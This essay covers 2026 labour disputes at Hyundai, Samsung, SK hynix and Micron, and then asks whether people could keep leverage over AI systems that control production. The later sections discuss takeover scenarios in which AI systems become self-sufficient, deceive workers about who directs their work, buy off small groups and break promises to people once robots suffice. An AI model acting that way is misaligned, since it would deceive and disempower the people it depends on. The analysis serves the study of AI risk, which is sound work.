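One advantage of striking in 2026 was that Hyundai had no robots that could have replaced the strikers. If the Atlas robots work well in Georgia, Hyundai will find it easier to bring them to South Korea, and the union will have less bargaining power when it negotiates over them.

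### Chip workers and the profits of the AI boom

Workers who make memory chips won much more money in 2026. Their dispute was over sharing the record profits from AI data centres' heavy demand for memory, not over keeping out machines.

Up to 48,000 Samsung Electronics workers were due to strike in May, but the company and the union reached a deal one day before (박, 2026, *AI 호황에 성과급 눈높이도 '쑥'*). Samsung agreed to fund special bonuses with 10.5% of the chip division's performance. If that means operating profit, which was 142.9 trillion won in the first half of the year, the bonuses for that period would total about 15 trillion won.

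Samsung workers outside the chip division got far less. *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026) reports that employees in the division that makes phones, televisions and appliances received shares worth about 6 million won each. Industry estimates put bonuses in the chip division at up to 600 million won.

A strike in the chip division would also have threatened far more profit. In the first half of 2026, that division earned about 790 billion won a day, while the consumer division earned about 12 billion. Samsung says the bonuses differ because the divisions' results differ. Consumer workers reply that they have little control over those results, since the rise in memory prices that raises the chip division's profits also makes their products more expensive to build. In August they demanded 1,000 shares each, at a total cost of more than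 12 trillion won, but the head of their division effectively refused.

The deal also divided the workforce. Samsung's largest union, which chip workers dominate, plans to negotiate alone in 2027. It won a large sum for some members, but many members left, and by June it had reportedly lost its majority status, leaving it less able to represent the whole workforce (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*).

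At SK hynix, Samsung's main South Korean rival in memory chips, the dispute was over how to pay the bonus. In August, production workers rejected a deal to pay 40% of it in cash and 60% in company shares, by a margin of 25 votes out of about 15,000. Three weeks later, 57% approved an even split, which ended the talks without a strike (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*).

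Under the revised deal, SK hynix will cover workers' losses if their shares have fallen by the first day they can sell them. In return, the workers accepted that the company could defer part of their pay in years when it makes a loss (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "60여 차례 설명회 끝 타결*). Unlike a permanent pay rise, a share of profits can be worth a great deal in a boom and nothing in a slump.

### A union split at Micron

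The American chipmaker Micron faced similar demands in Taiwan. Two unions in Taoyuan and Taichung together had about 10,000 members, two-thirds of Micron's staff in those cities. They asked for a one-off payment of 83 months' wages on top of the existing bonus, and for 15% of operating profit from the next financial year. Their position was strong because Taiwan is a key production base for Micron's memory chips and supplies were already tight, according to Evertiq's *Micron's Taoyuan workers greenlight strike* (2026).

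Micron promised its Taiwanese workers up to 68 months' pay while the unions were threatening to strike (The Jakarta Post, *Micron promises Taiwan workers up to 68 months' pay after strike threat*, 2026). The company's offer and the unions' demand may not cover the same payments, so the offer was not necessarily four-fifths of the demand.

On 21 October the Taichung union signed a separate agreement and withdrew from mediation. The Taoyuan union's chairman says Micron would show him the terms only if his union first signed a confidentiality agreement and promised not to strike. He refused. The next day his union began a 24-hour strike, the first in Taiwan's chip industry, but only its 11 officers took part (李, 2026, *美光罷工2》四大訴求遭台中先「偷跑」*). A strike that small served as a warning and could hardly have affected production.

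Micron's offer kept the old bonus scheme and added a quarterly bonus, half in cash and half in shares. *美光罷工3》台中工會批桃園罷工「殺雞取卵」* (李, 2026) reports that the offer didn't state what share of profits or revenue would go to workers. During the strike, 1,633 of the 1,637 Taoyuan members who voted rejected it. In a second vote in late November, 84.6% of 1,852 voters were still against, according to *美光桃園1117調解方案投票「八成反對」* (李, 2026). The union also objected to a clause that would restrict its right to strike. The dispute was still unresolved, and the two sides were due to meet for mediation on 26 November.

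Micron's separate deal with Taichung shows why it matters that workers act together. If Micron can keep its Taichung factories running, a strike in Taoyuan threatens only part of its output in Taiwan. An official on the Taichung side had already criticised the Taoyuan strike as killing the hen to get the eggs.

### Agreements that limit technology

Some American unions have won contract clauses that limit automation. In October 2024, dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The six-year contract they ratified in February 2025 raises basic pay from $39 to $63 an hour. It also keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, which work without any human involvement. Employers must negotiate staffing and job protections with the union before they introduce semi-automated equipment.

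This is much closer to what Hyundai's union wanted. But the dockworkers were defending a ban already in their previous contract, which is easier than winning a new one. They also belonged to a single union along the whole coast, so shipping companies couldn't simply divert cargo to the next port. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had publicly taken their side on automation. Rotterdam's dockworkers, by contrast, won only temporary job guarantees.

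Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the Writers Guild of America's agreement from that year, a studio can't treat AI-generated text as a script's source material, since doing so might reduce a writer's pay or credit. It also can't require writers to use AI, and it must tell them if any material it gives them was generated by AI. Those clauses don't prevent a studio from hiring fewer writers. The guild also left open whether studios could train AI on its members' scripts.

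The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won different protections in the same year. Producers need an actor's consent to create a digital copy of that actor, and they have to pay for using it. To use a synthetic performer who doesn't resemble any real actor, a producer only has to notify the union and give it an opportunity to bargain, so an actor can't refuse to be replaced by one.

### What separated the winners

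| Workers | What they could stop | How soon could machines replace them? | What they won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai | About 460 vehicles per hour of lost production | Not before 2028 | Money, 500 hires, consultation on robots |
| Samsung, chips | A division earning 790 billion won a day | No replacement in prospect during the dispute | Very large bonuses |
| Samsung, consumer products | A division earning 12 billion won a day | No replacement in prospect during the dispute | About 6 million won each in shares |
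| SK hynix | Memory chips in short supply | No replacement in prospect during the dispute | More of the bonus in cash, cover for share losses |
| Micron, Taoyuan | Part of Micron's output in Taiwan | No replacement in prospect during the dispute | Offers of money, but no settlement by late November |
| American dockworkers | Ports along a whole coast | Years, because terminals need rebuilding | Higher pay, a continued ban on full automation |
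| Hollywood writers | New scripts | Not in 2023 | Higher pay, limits on how studios use AI |

Groups that could stop more valuable work generally won more money. How quickly workers could be replaced doesn't explain the differences, because none of these employers could have replaced its workers quickly. Samsung's two divisions offer the clearest comparison, since they belong to the same company and settled under the same agreement. But the chip workers had both more bargaining power and more profit to share, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to what they won.

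Control over technology was harder to win than money. A bonus costs the employer a known amount or a fixed share of profit, and a profit-sharing bonus shrinks in a bad year. A veto over robots could affect every future investment, so an employer has reason to accept a long strike to avoid it. Workers may also prefer money now to a promise about 2028. If so, a union could bargain for bonuses while it is strongest and have little power left when employers bring in robots.

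Job security may also have made South Korean workers more willing to press for bonuses, because they had less reason to worry about losing their jobs. In a Bloomberg article republished by The Straits Times, Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, argues that strict labour laws already make it hard for companies to dismiss employees, so with the new deals workers have protection in bad times and extra pay in good ones.

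### Workers who had nothing to withhold

These disputes made international news because they involved large unions and, in most cases, companies with unusually high profits. They can't be used to judge how often workers win anything when an employer automates, or whether a typical strike pays for itself. A fair test would have to include the demands that employers refused. Several other South Korean unions copied the demand for a share of profits in 2026. At Kakao, which runs the country's largest messaging service, thousands of employees went on strike in June for up to 15% of operating profit, although the AI boom had not brought the company profits like Samsung's.

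Some people lost income without having a say in the negotiations. The Hyundai strikes put financial pressure on the company's parts suppliers, whose workers had no vote on the strikes or the settlement. Workers in Samsung's consumer business had unions, but they could threaten little of the company's profit.

Many of the people most affected by AI so far have had even less power. Call centres can shrink by not replacing staff who leave, so the remaining workers have no mass layoff to strike against. When companies stop hiring beginners in occupations exposed to AI, the young people shut out have no work to withhold, and the workers who could strike on their behalf may be the ones whose jobs are safest.

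## Could people withhold labour from production that AI systems control?

Hyundai's managers had a reason to settle because the company lost sales with every hour of strikes. AI systems that directed production and pursued their own goals might have no use for sales, but a strike could still hinder them if they needed the strikers' work. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suggests measuring how much by asking what share of its output a sector would lose if people could no longer do any of its work.

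In every major sector the answer has always been 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farms far more productive, but they would stand idle if nobody could farm. Cotra defines three stages at which this changes:

- Adequacy: machines can just carry on by themselves. Losing the people would still be a catastrophe for output, but some production would continue.
- Parity: losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people.
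- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left, because they only get in the way. Chess is already at this stage, since a human partner can do no better than agree with the computer on every move.

The share of output lost without people and the share lost without machines can add up to more than 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farms, for example, would probably lose well over 90% of their output without modern machinery and all of it without people.

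### How each stage changes the bargain

The formula behind the mechanic's wage also works for a bargain between people as a whole and the AI systems. Suppose the two sides together produce 100 units and split the gain from cooperating evenly:

what people get = (100 + p − a) / 2

Here p is what people could produce without the AI systems, and a is what the AI systems could produce without people. The values below are illustrative.

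| Stage | AI systems alone | People alone | Output lost if all people stop | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 30 | 98 | 64 |
| Parity | 20 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Between parity and supremacy | 75 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 1 | None, output rises by 5 | 1 |

At parity, people get exactly half. At supremacy, there is no gain to split, so people get only what they can produce alone. Adequacy barely changes their share, but it makes a strike less dangerous to the AI systems. Before adequacy, a long enough strike would shut the systems down, but afterwards they could survive on very little and slowly rebuild, if they could wait longer than the strikers.

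People also lose bargaining power when they become less able to manage without AI systems. If AI systems ran the farms and waterworks for 20 years and people forgot how to run them, p would fall even if the AI systems still needed just as much human help.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) also treats the relationship between people and AI systems as a bargain. In its model, people can affect AI systems through what they supply, such as labour and chips, and through the losses they can impose. Each side's position depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating, so the two sides don't have to hold talks. As its title indicates, the paper predicts that cooperation will break down when one side is far more capable.

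Both models leave open whether the AI systems would bargain at all. Sceptics point out that people don't trade with ants, supposedly because ants have nothing that people couldn't simply take. Grace (2023) thinks this explanation is broadly wrong. Ants could do useful jobs inside pipes and walls, but people can't explain the jobs to them or agree on a price with them. AI systems can do both with people, but would have no reason to once machines could do the same work for less.

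### What would AI systems need from people?

Cotra applies her three stages separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes the chip factories, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She thinks research is very close to adequacy. Her best guess is that it would still stop within weeks if AI agents had to do it alone, but she wouldn't be shocked to learn that they could already keep it going. She expects research to reach parity about two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. Staff at AI companies would then have no leverage, but the people who maintain power lines might still have a great deal.

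Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes the point at which withholding labour would no longer give people bargaining power. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every person had died. This depends on what equipment people have installed as well as on what AI can do. If people still ran the power stations, even very capable systems might lose electricity before they could build robots to take over. In the version in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. A strike could matter most in that situation.

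Those tasks begin in mines. Quartz from Spruce Pine in North Carolina becomes silicon ingots and then wafers, as Globaia shows in its map of AI's supply chain. Chip factories print circuits on the wafers using light from tin droplets, which lasers vaporise at 50,000 a second. The blogger dnhkng writes in *The Silicon Leash* that only one company, ASML, makes the machines that do this, and that it has more than 5,000 suppliers. An advanced chip factory costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build.

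| Work that people do | What would happen if they stopped |
|---|---|
| Running and repairing power stations and grids | AI systems could start to lose power within days or weeks |
| Repairing data centres | Compute would shrink as equipment failed |
| Running chip factories | Compute would stop growing once stocks of new chips ran out |
| Making and servicing ASML's machines | New factories couldn't open, and existing ones would gradually break down |
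| Mining and refining materials | Chip factories would stop once they had used up their stocks |

Chip workers could stop AI systems from expanding by halting production, but only power workers could quickly shut down systems that were already running. Existing chips would keep working for a long time. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the lifetime of an AI chip as about five to seven years. If every chip lasted six years and production had been doubling annually, just over half of all working chips would be less than a year old. If production then stopped, less than 2% of compute would wear out in the first year, and about half would still work after five years.

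### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be self-sufficient by early 2036. Timothy Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee is more doubtful than Cotra about robot hardware, but accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines for them, for instance with bigger knobs. Cotra thinks AI systems might not need such robots, because highly intelligent systems could direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee thinks smart enough AI would probably find some solution, but that it could take decades.

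Another disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the skill that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know how to handle a particular machine or fault.

The chipmakers TSMC and Samsung show how much this knowledge matters. They use the same ASML equipment, but in one advanced generation of chips in 2025, more than 90% of TSMC's chips worked, compared with about 50% of Samsung's, according to dnhkng. Samsung had been trying to catch up for years. It still makes chips, but it needs about 1.8 times as many wafers as TSMC to get the same number of working ones. AI systems that lacked TSMC's expertise might likewise still be able to produce chips, but at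 a higher cost. However, Samsung's engineers have plenty of tacit knowledge of their own, which the AI systems might also lack.

Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating scarce experts is profitable. She also expects AI systems to get better at working out unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and trial and error. Companies have already started collecting training data in other trades. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* that one lab offers free plumbing, electrical and air-conditioning repairs and records the work with wearable sensors to train robots. Tacit knowledge therefore looks like a temporary obstacle to automation, and companies may pay workers to help remove it.

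Lee has a stronger argument about how many people would be needed. Cotra asks whether millions of robots could sustain a large AI population with only thousands of people helping. Lee doubts it, because the work is spread across so many places. If a machine at a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of a job, that person has to be in Chile.

A rough calculation supports Lee. Suppose there are 100,000 mines, factories, power stations and data centres, and each needs one person present at all times. A week has 168 hours, so if each person worked 40 of them, the sites would need about 420,000 people, even if most had only a few minutes of work a day. Capable mobile robots could cut that number sharply, but they would have to be stationed at every site too.

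Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map the supply chain and track how that number falls. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He says a rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, but few of the robots do paid work, so Lee's forecast is still plausible.

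### Would AI systems have reason to keep people alive?

AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, because nobody would be left to run the grid or make chips. A system with long-term goals would need to survive to pursue them, so it would have a reason to keep people alive. The argument doesn't apply to a system without long-term goals, but such a system would also have less reason to take control.

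AI Impacts argues that a very intelligent system that taught itself the missing skills couldn't be sure of them without practice, and that people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they would detect its bad intentions. The AI might also persuade or force people to do the work, but it would need a large and widely scattered group to cooperate. One reader commented that the essay overstates these difficulties because it doesn't look for partial solutions as an AI in that position would. The reader agrees that the AI would need people for some time and thinks the useful question is how long.

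Even if the argument is right, only the people whose work the AI systems need would have this protection. A system that depended on ten million technicians and miners would have no economic reason to feed the other eight billion people, except those who supported the ten million. It would also have reason to keep those workers productive, but not necessarily to pay them well or let them leave.

In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng argues that an AI would need a working economy, including consumers with money, for at least 10 to 20 years. Chip factories need suppliers that also sell to carmakers and hospitals, and a supplier may close if those customers stop buying. This is a good argument about companies that have to make a profit, but AI systems that controlled production could keep an essential chemical plant open at a loss, so they might not need consumers at all.

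*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) looks at a different benefit of AI systems' dependence on people. If people repair or restart failed systems, and prefer the ones that treat them well, those systems are more likely to survive. This effect weakens if AI systems learn to restore themselves or become so numerous that people can help only a few. If a million people could each restore ten systems a year, for example, their choices would matter a great deal to a population of ten million systems but very little to a population of a billion. The paper also finds that an AI population that relies entirely on human help declines along with the human population, while one that is independent enough can keep growing as people disappear.

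### AI agents as employers

AI agents have begun to hire people. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes another agent that advertised for a café barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made job offers. Andon's café in Sweden has passed an inspection by the labour authorities.

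The staff still have practical knowledge that the agents lack. At Andon's Stockholm café, the agent ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. It then suggested using a high-speed oven, and the baristas had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

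The people at Andon Labs can overrule their agents, so none of this is AI-controlled production. The company, not Luna, also legally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay, so the two workers would be bargaining with Andon Labs if they went on strike.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, comes closer to a labour market for AI agents, which can use it to post tasks, choose workers and pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, and that contract and labour law were written without this arrangement in mind. Early advertisements offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington and $100 an hour to play exhibition badminton, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*.

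Most of the demand doesn't seem to come from AI. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks visible at the end of May, all or nearly all from RentAHuman. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, and those came from 20 account names. The labels are unverified. About 49% of all the tasks required physical action, 37% called for photographs as proof and 31% required workers to prove their identity.

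On RentAHuman, people looking for work far outnumber the jobs. The site's *Hire humans for any task* claims more than 787,000 worker profiles, while Semafor reported just over 11,000 job advertisements in the site's first weeks. Even if all of those advertisements were still open, there would be about 70 profiles for each. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing in that time. Someone who refuses a task loses the pay, and the agent can choose another applicant.

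RentAHuman's founders expect AI to create more human work. But the real deployments they list on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, include collecting data for AI and robotics companies. Some of that data could help robots take over the kind of work RentAHuman offers.

### When AI directs the workers

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to direct large numbers of manual workers before robots can replace them, because directing workers only requires AI to get better at thinking and planning. Workers could wear cameras and microphones, and AI could tell each of them what to do next. It could also coordinate whole factories and construction projects.

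Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that having AI systems direct human workers would raise physical output about tenfold. In their estimate, ordinary workers would become roughly twice as productive by working more like the best ones, better-run firms would triple output again, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together these gains would raise output twelvefold, which they round down to ten because they are very unsure of each factor.

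A general strike would then threaten much more output than it does today, but individual workers would be easier to replace. Suppose AI systems need 1,000 repair workers and only 1,000 people have the skill. If 100 of them refuse, 100 jobs stay empty. If AI can guide any of a million people through the same repairs, more than 999,000 would have to refuse before one job stays empty. The AI systems would only have to offer enough pay to attract one person in a thousand.

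Davidson and Hadshar think pay for manual work might rise at this stage, because AI would have made office work worthless and physical labour would be in demand. A large supply of former office workers could prevent that. They also expect pay to become more equal if AI guidance makes workers more interchangeable.

A novice following instructions through an earpiece can be told which part to remove, but may still lack a steady hand or a feel for when a bolt is about to break. According to dnhkng, TSMC gives the American recruits for its Arizona factory 12 to 18 months of hands-on training in Taiwan, even though they are already engineers and their teachers are cooperating. People with skills like these would be the hardest to replace with directed labour.

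Workers also may not know that AI systems control production. A contractor who repairs a power line can't tell from the work order whether a manager or an AI system decided on the repair, or what the electricity is for. AI systems could mislead each worker separately about this, and people who think they are doing an ordinary job have no reason to strike.

Lee thinks a society where AI makes all the decisions and people follow instructions could be possible at least a decade before robots can do everything. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, but whether they could refuse would depend partly on how they got their food.

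### Who could wait longer?

AI systems that controlled production would also control much of what people live on. If households had food for two weeks and the AI systems had spare parts for a year, the strikers would have to give in first, even if the AI systems couldn't last forever without their labour. Earlier strikers could buy food from shops that their employer didn't own. People striking against AI systems would need farms, water supplies and power supplies that they could run themselves.

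A strike at the power stations has the same problem. It could stop AI systems faster than any other strike, but it would also cut off hospitals, pumps and refrigerators unless the workers could keep supplying them. The workers therefore need equipment that lets them choose what to disconnect, and the skill to run it.

The AI systems could also use the time before a strike to become less dependent on human workers. Just as high pay gives an employer a reason to automate, the threat of a strike would give AI systems a reason to build robots, even expensive ones. How fast they could build the robots would then matter most.

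Davidson and Hadshar think that AI-run factories might at first double the number of robots in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six. Suppose robots can already do any physical task, but there are only enough of them to do 1% of the work. They could do all of it in just under seven years if their number doubled every year, compared with about 40 years if it doubled every six. This calculation leaves out growth in the amount of work and improvements in manufacturing that would speed up later doublings.

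The difference between seven and 40 years is similar to the gap between Cotra's and Lee's forecasts, but both periods begin only once robots are good enough. Human leverage would disappear completely only after robots had also replaced the last skilled specialists. It would weaken well before that, as the people still needed became fewer and easier to pay individually.

### Which workers would have the most leverage?

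| Workers | Leverage over AI-controlled production | How it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Power and grid repair crews | Highest, because a stoppage acts quickly | Backup lines and mobile robots that can repair varied sites |
| Chip-factory and lithography specialists | High over growth, low over existing systems | AI learns their tacit knowledge, or accepts lower yields |
| Miners and suppliers of rare materials | High only where stocks are small and other sources are scarce | New sources, larger stocks or substitutes |
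| Manual workers directed by AI | Low individually, high only if nearly everyone refuses | Enough general-purpose robots |
| AI researchers | High before AI research reaches adequacy | AI systems that can improve themselves |
| Performers, carers and judges | Almost none, because AI systems don't need their work | Nothing to end |

A joint refusal by power crews and chip specialists would be stronger than either group's alone, because it would threaten both the systems already running and their future growth. Both groups could lose most of their leverage within about ten years if Cotra is right, or keep it for several decades if Lee is.

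Using this leverage would be harder than organising an ordinary strike. The workers live in different countries and work for different companies, and most have never had a reason to deal with one another. Two unions in a single country couldn't stop Micron once one of them had signed a separate deal. AI systems could offer separate deals to far more groups, and as the number of people they needed fell to thousands or hundreds, buying everyone's cooperation would become cheap. Cotra worries about this stage because a small number of willing or coerced people could then be enough.

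People would have the best chance of collectively refusing to work if they prepared while AI systems still depended on millions of workers. They would need to know who controlled production, keep supplies that didn't depend on AI, and agree in advance on what would make them stop work. Engineers would also have to keep practising skills that AI had made unprofitable, because if they could no longer run a power station themselves, they would have little to withhold except their help to the AI systems running it.

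If AI systems promised people food and income in return for work, the systems would have no economic reason to keep that promise once robots could do the work. A wage agreement would therefore be worth much less to people than an agreement that gave them lasting control of the power stations and chip factories.

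## Would people keep political influence if their work were not needed?

AI systems in control of production might break their promises once robots could do people's work, and some writers fear that human governments would do the same. They argue that states and owners of capital conceded the vote, public schooling and welfare largely because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did the work and the fighting, and the machines' owners paid most of the tax, governments would have less reason to honour those rights.

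### How a government could stop depending on its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence without any AI system trying to seize power. People steer economies and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have an influence that nobody planned, because an economy that runs on human work has to keep workers healthy, educated and fairly willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never been without it. They expect it to weaken in steps:

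1. Competition pushes firms to replace workers with AI and to let it choose investments and suppliers.
2. Wages shrink as a share of income, so households' spending has less effect on what the economy produces.
3. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from people's pay, so they gain less by educating people.
4. AI takes over work in armies, police forces, ministries and courts. Fewer soldiers and officials are in a position to refuse an order, and better surveillance makes protest easier to prevent.
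5. Companies use their growing wealth to win laws and public support for more automation.

People could lose political influence even if elections continued and they became richer. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws too complex for voters to follow. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities.

A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the government for money. This would give it economic leverage over them, whereas a government that relies on its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation.

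*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations look after people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but educating workers would no longer earn the government its money back. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could also fall behind rivals that let theirs keep the money.

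A government's sources of revenue could serve as a warning sign. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country (most members are rich democracies). Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a shift towards figures like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's as evidence that the curse had begun. But Norway is one of the world's strongest democracies, so the source of revenue can't fully explain whether people keep political influence.

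In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that elites who no longer depended on workers would have reason to dismantle public education and no reason to support a basic income. He treats this as a catastrophe worth preparing for, not as the most likely future.

### Did the threat of revolution win the vote?

These arguments assume that ruling groups share power mainly when they have to. The best-known economic theory of how the vote spread is consistent with that assumption. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites feared revolution and could not calm people with promises, so they gave the vote to people who would probably use it to tax them.

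The elite could offer the poor money in a year of unrest, but their promises of future payments failed because everyone knew the payments would stop once the unrest faded. The vote gave the poor control over future taxes, so they no longer had to rely on the elite's word.

Suppose permanent redistribution would be worth 10 a year to a poor person, and a revolution 6 a year after allowing for the damage. If the elite pays only in years when a revolution is possible, the model values its promise, made in such a year, at:

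value of the promise = 10 × (1 − β × (1 − q))

Here q is the chance that a revolution is possible in any later year, and β is how much people value next year's income compared with this year's (0.95 in the table).

| Chance of a threat each year | Value of the promise, per year | What prevents a revolution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.45 | Only the vote |
| 50% | 5.25 | Only the vote |
| 90% | 9.05 | Payments are enough |

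Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites grant a lasting right, the vote, when the threat of revolution is rare, but only make payments when it is frequent. They use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party and a strong labour movement, got a welfare state long before it got full democracy in 1919.

British history offers some support for the idea that governments extend the vote because they fear unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the electoral reform of 1832, said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. But a few hand-picked cases can't show how often fear led to reform.

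Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They could not measure the fear of revolution directly, so they counted revolutionary events in other countries, which might inspire rebels at home and alarm rulers. Each extra event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries and a 75% increase in the odds of a major reform, which would turn a 5% chance into about 8%. The result held after they allowed for income, education, war and other influences. Unmeasured differences would need to be at least 2.5 times as important as the measured ones to explain it away.

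This is good evidence that unrest helped to spread the vote, but it doesn't show that elites extended the vote because they needed workers. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor have power because they can seize the elite's property, and strikes play no part. Automating factories would leave that threat in place, but automating the police and army might remove it.

Aidt and Jensen's own model includes this possibility. In it, rulers prefer repression when it costs less than their total loss under democracy. If they would lose 1 unit a year forever, and β is again 0.95, that loss is worth 20 today. They would then extend the vote if repression cost 30, but would repress if AI surveillance cut that cost to 10.

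Reform also had causes other than fear. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between elite factions and pressure from the middle class probably all contributed, especially to women gaining the vote. Rights that people won by persuasion may depend less on their ability to make threats.

The theory is weakest on the question that matters most here because it assumes that people who gain the vote can't later lose it. But France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, then took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851.

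### Does oil wealth weaken democracy?

Oil-rich states are the closest existing example of governments that can fund themselves without most of their citizens' work. Many have done badly despite their wealth, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after Ross allowed for income and other differences, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for stronger security forces, and it produces growth without the social changes that usually encourage democracy.

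Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing countries can confuse cause and effect, because a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. So they followed individual countries over long periods, including years before those countries relied on resources. Countries did not become more authoritarian as their reliance grew, and in many of the tests they became more democratic.

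Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record mixes two periods. Foreign companies took much of the profit from developing countries' oil until governments gained control of it in the 1970s. After that, Andersen and Ross found, oil did make authoritarian countries less likely to become democratic. Their explanation fits the theory, since oil can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government receives the money.

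Oil may help dictators stay in power, but it may not endanger established democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. Its sovereign wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

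Dictators also differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that such a ruler can go back to repression later, and that AI would make revolts easier to detect.

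AI could have a stronger effect than oil because it could also staff the army and the civil service, and it won't run out. But much of the AI industry is in the United States, and the evidence on oil is most reassuring for established democracies like it. However, most Norwegians of working age have jobs and pay tax, so Norway's experience isn't evidence of what would happen to a democracy whose citizens contribute almost nothing.

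### Can people without jobs keep their influence?

Pensioners keep their votes and public pensions even though no employer needs them. The essay *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* argues that AI would leave people powerless, but it gives the example of pensioners as the most likely way for this prediction to fail. It calls retired baby boomers the most powerful group in every Western country, without giving data. Even a weaker claim would count against the idea that governments care only about people who produce something.

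Pensioners, though, have allies in today's workers. Workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, so they have their own reasons to protect pensions. They also pay much of the tax that funds pensions. In a fully automated society, people could seek support only from one another and from the owners of the machines.

*When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* argues that a group has power if it can coordinate and can also either fight or withhold work that others depend on. This seems to predict that countries would become less democratic as people moved into services, which hasn't happened. The essay replies that lorry drivers and dockworkers can still paralyse France, where services make up about 80% of the economy, and that everyone else benefits from their leverage. It admits that this reply is hard to disprove, since it is consistent with democracy surviving until machines have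 replaced the last vital worker.

In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, sets out three views of what would happen if people's work were not needed. The first is that rights and welfare are a "thin veneer" over leverage and would disappear once owners no longer needed workers. The second, "deep utopia", is that people want to look after one another and will do so generously once AI makes that cheap. Leicht's own view, the "thick veneer", is that institutions would work well for some time after full automation and then slowly decay.

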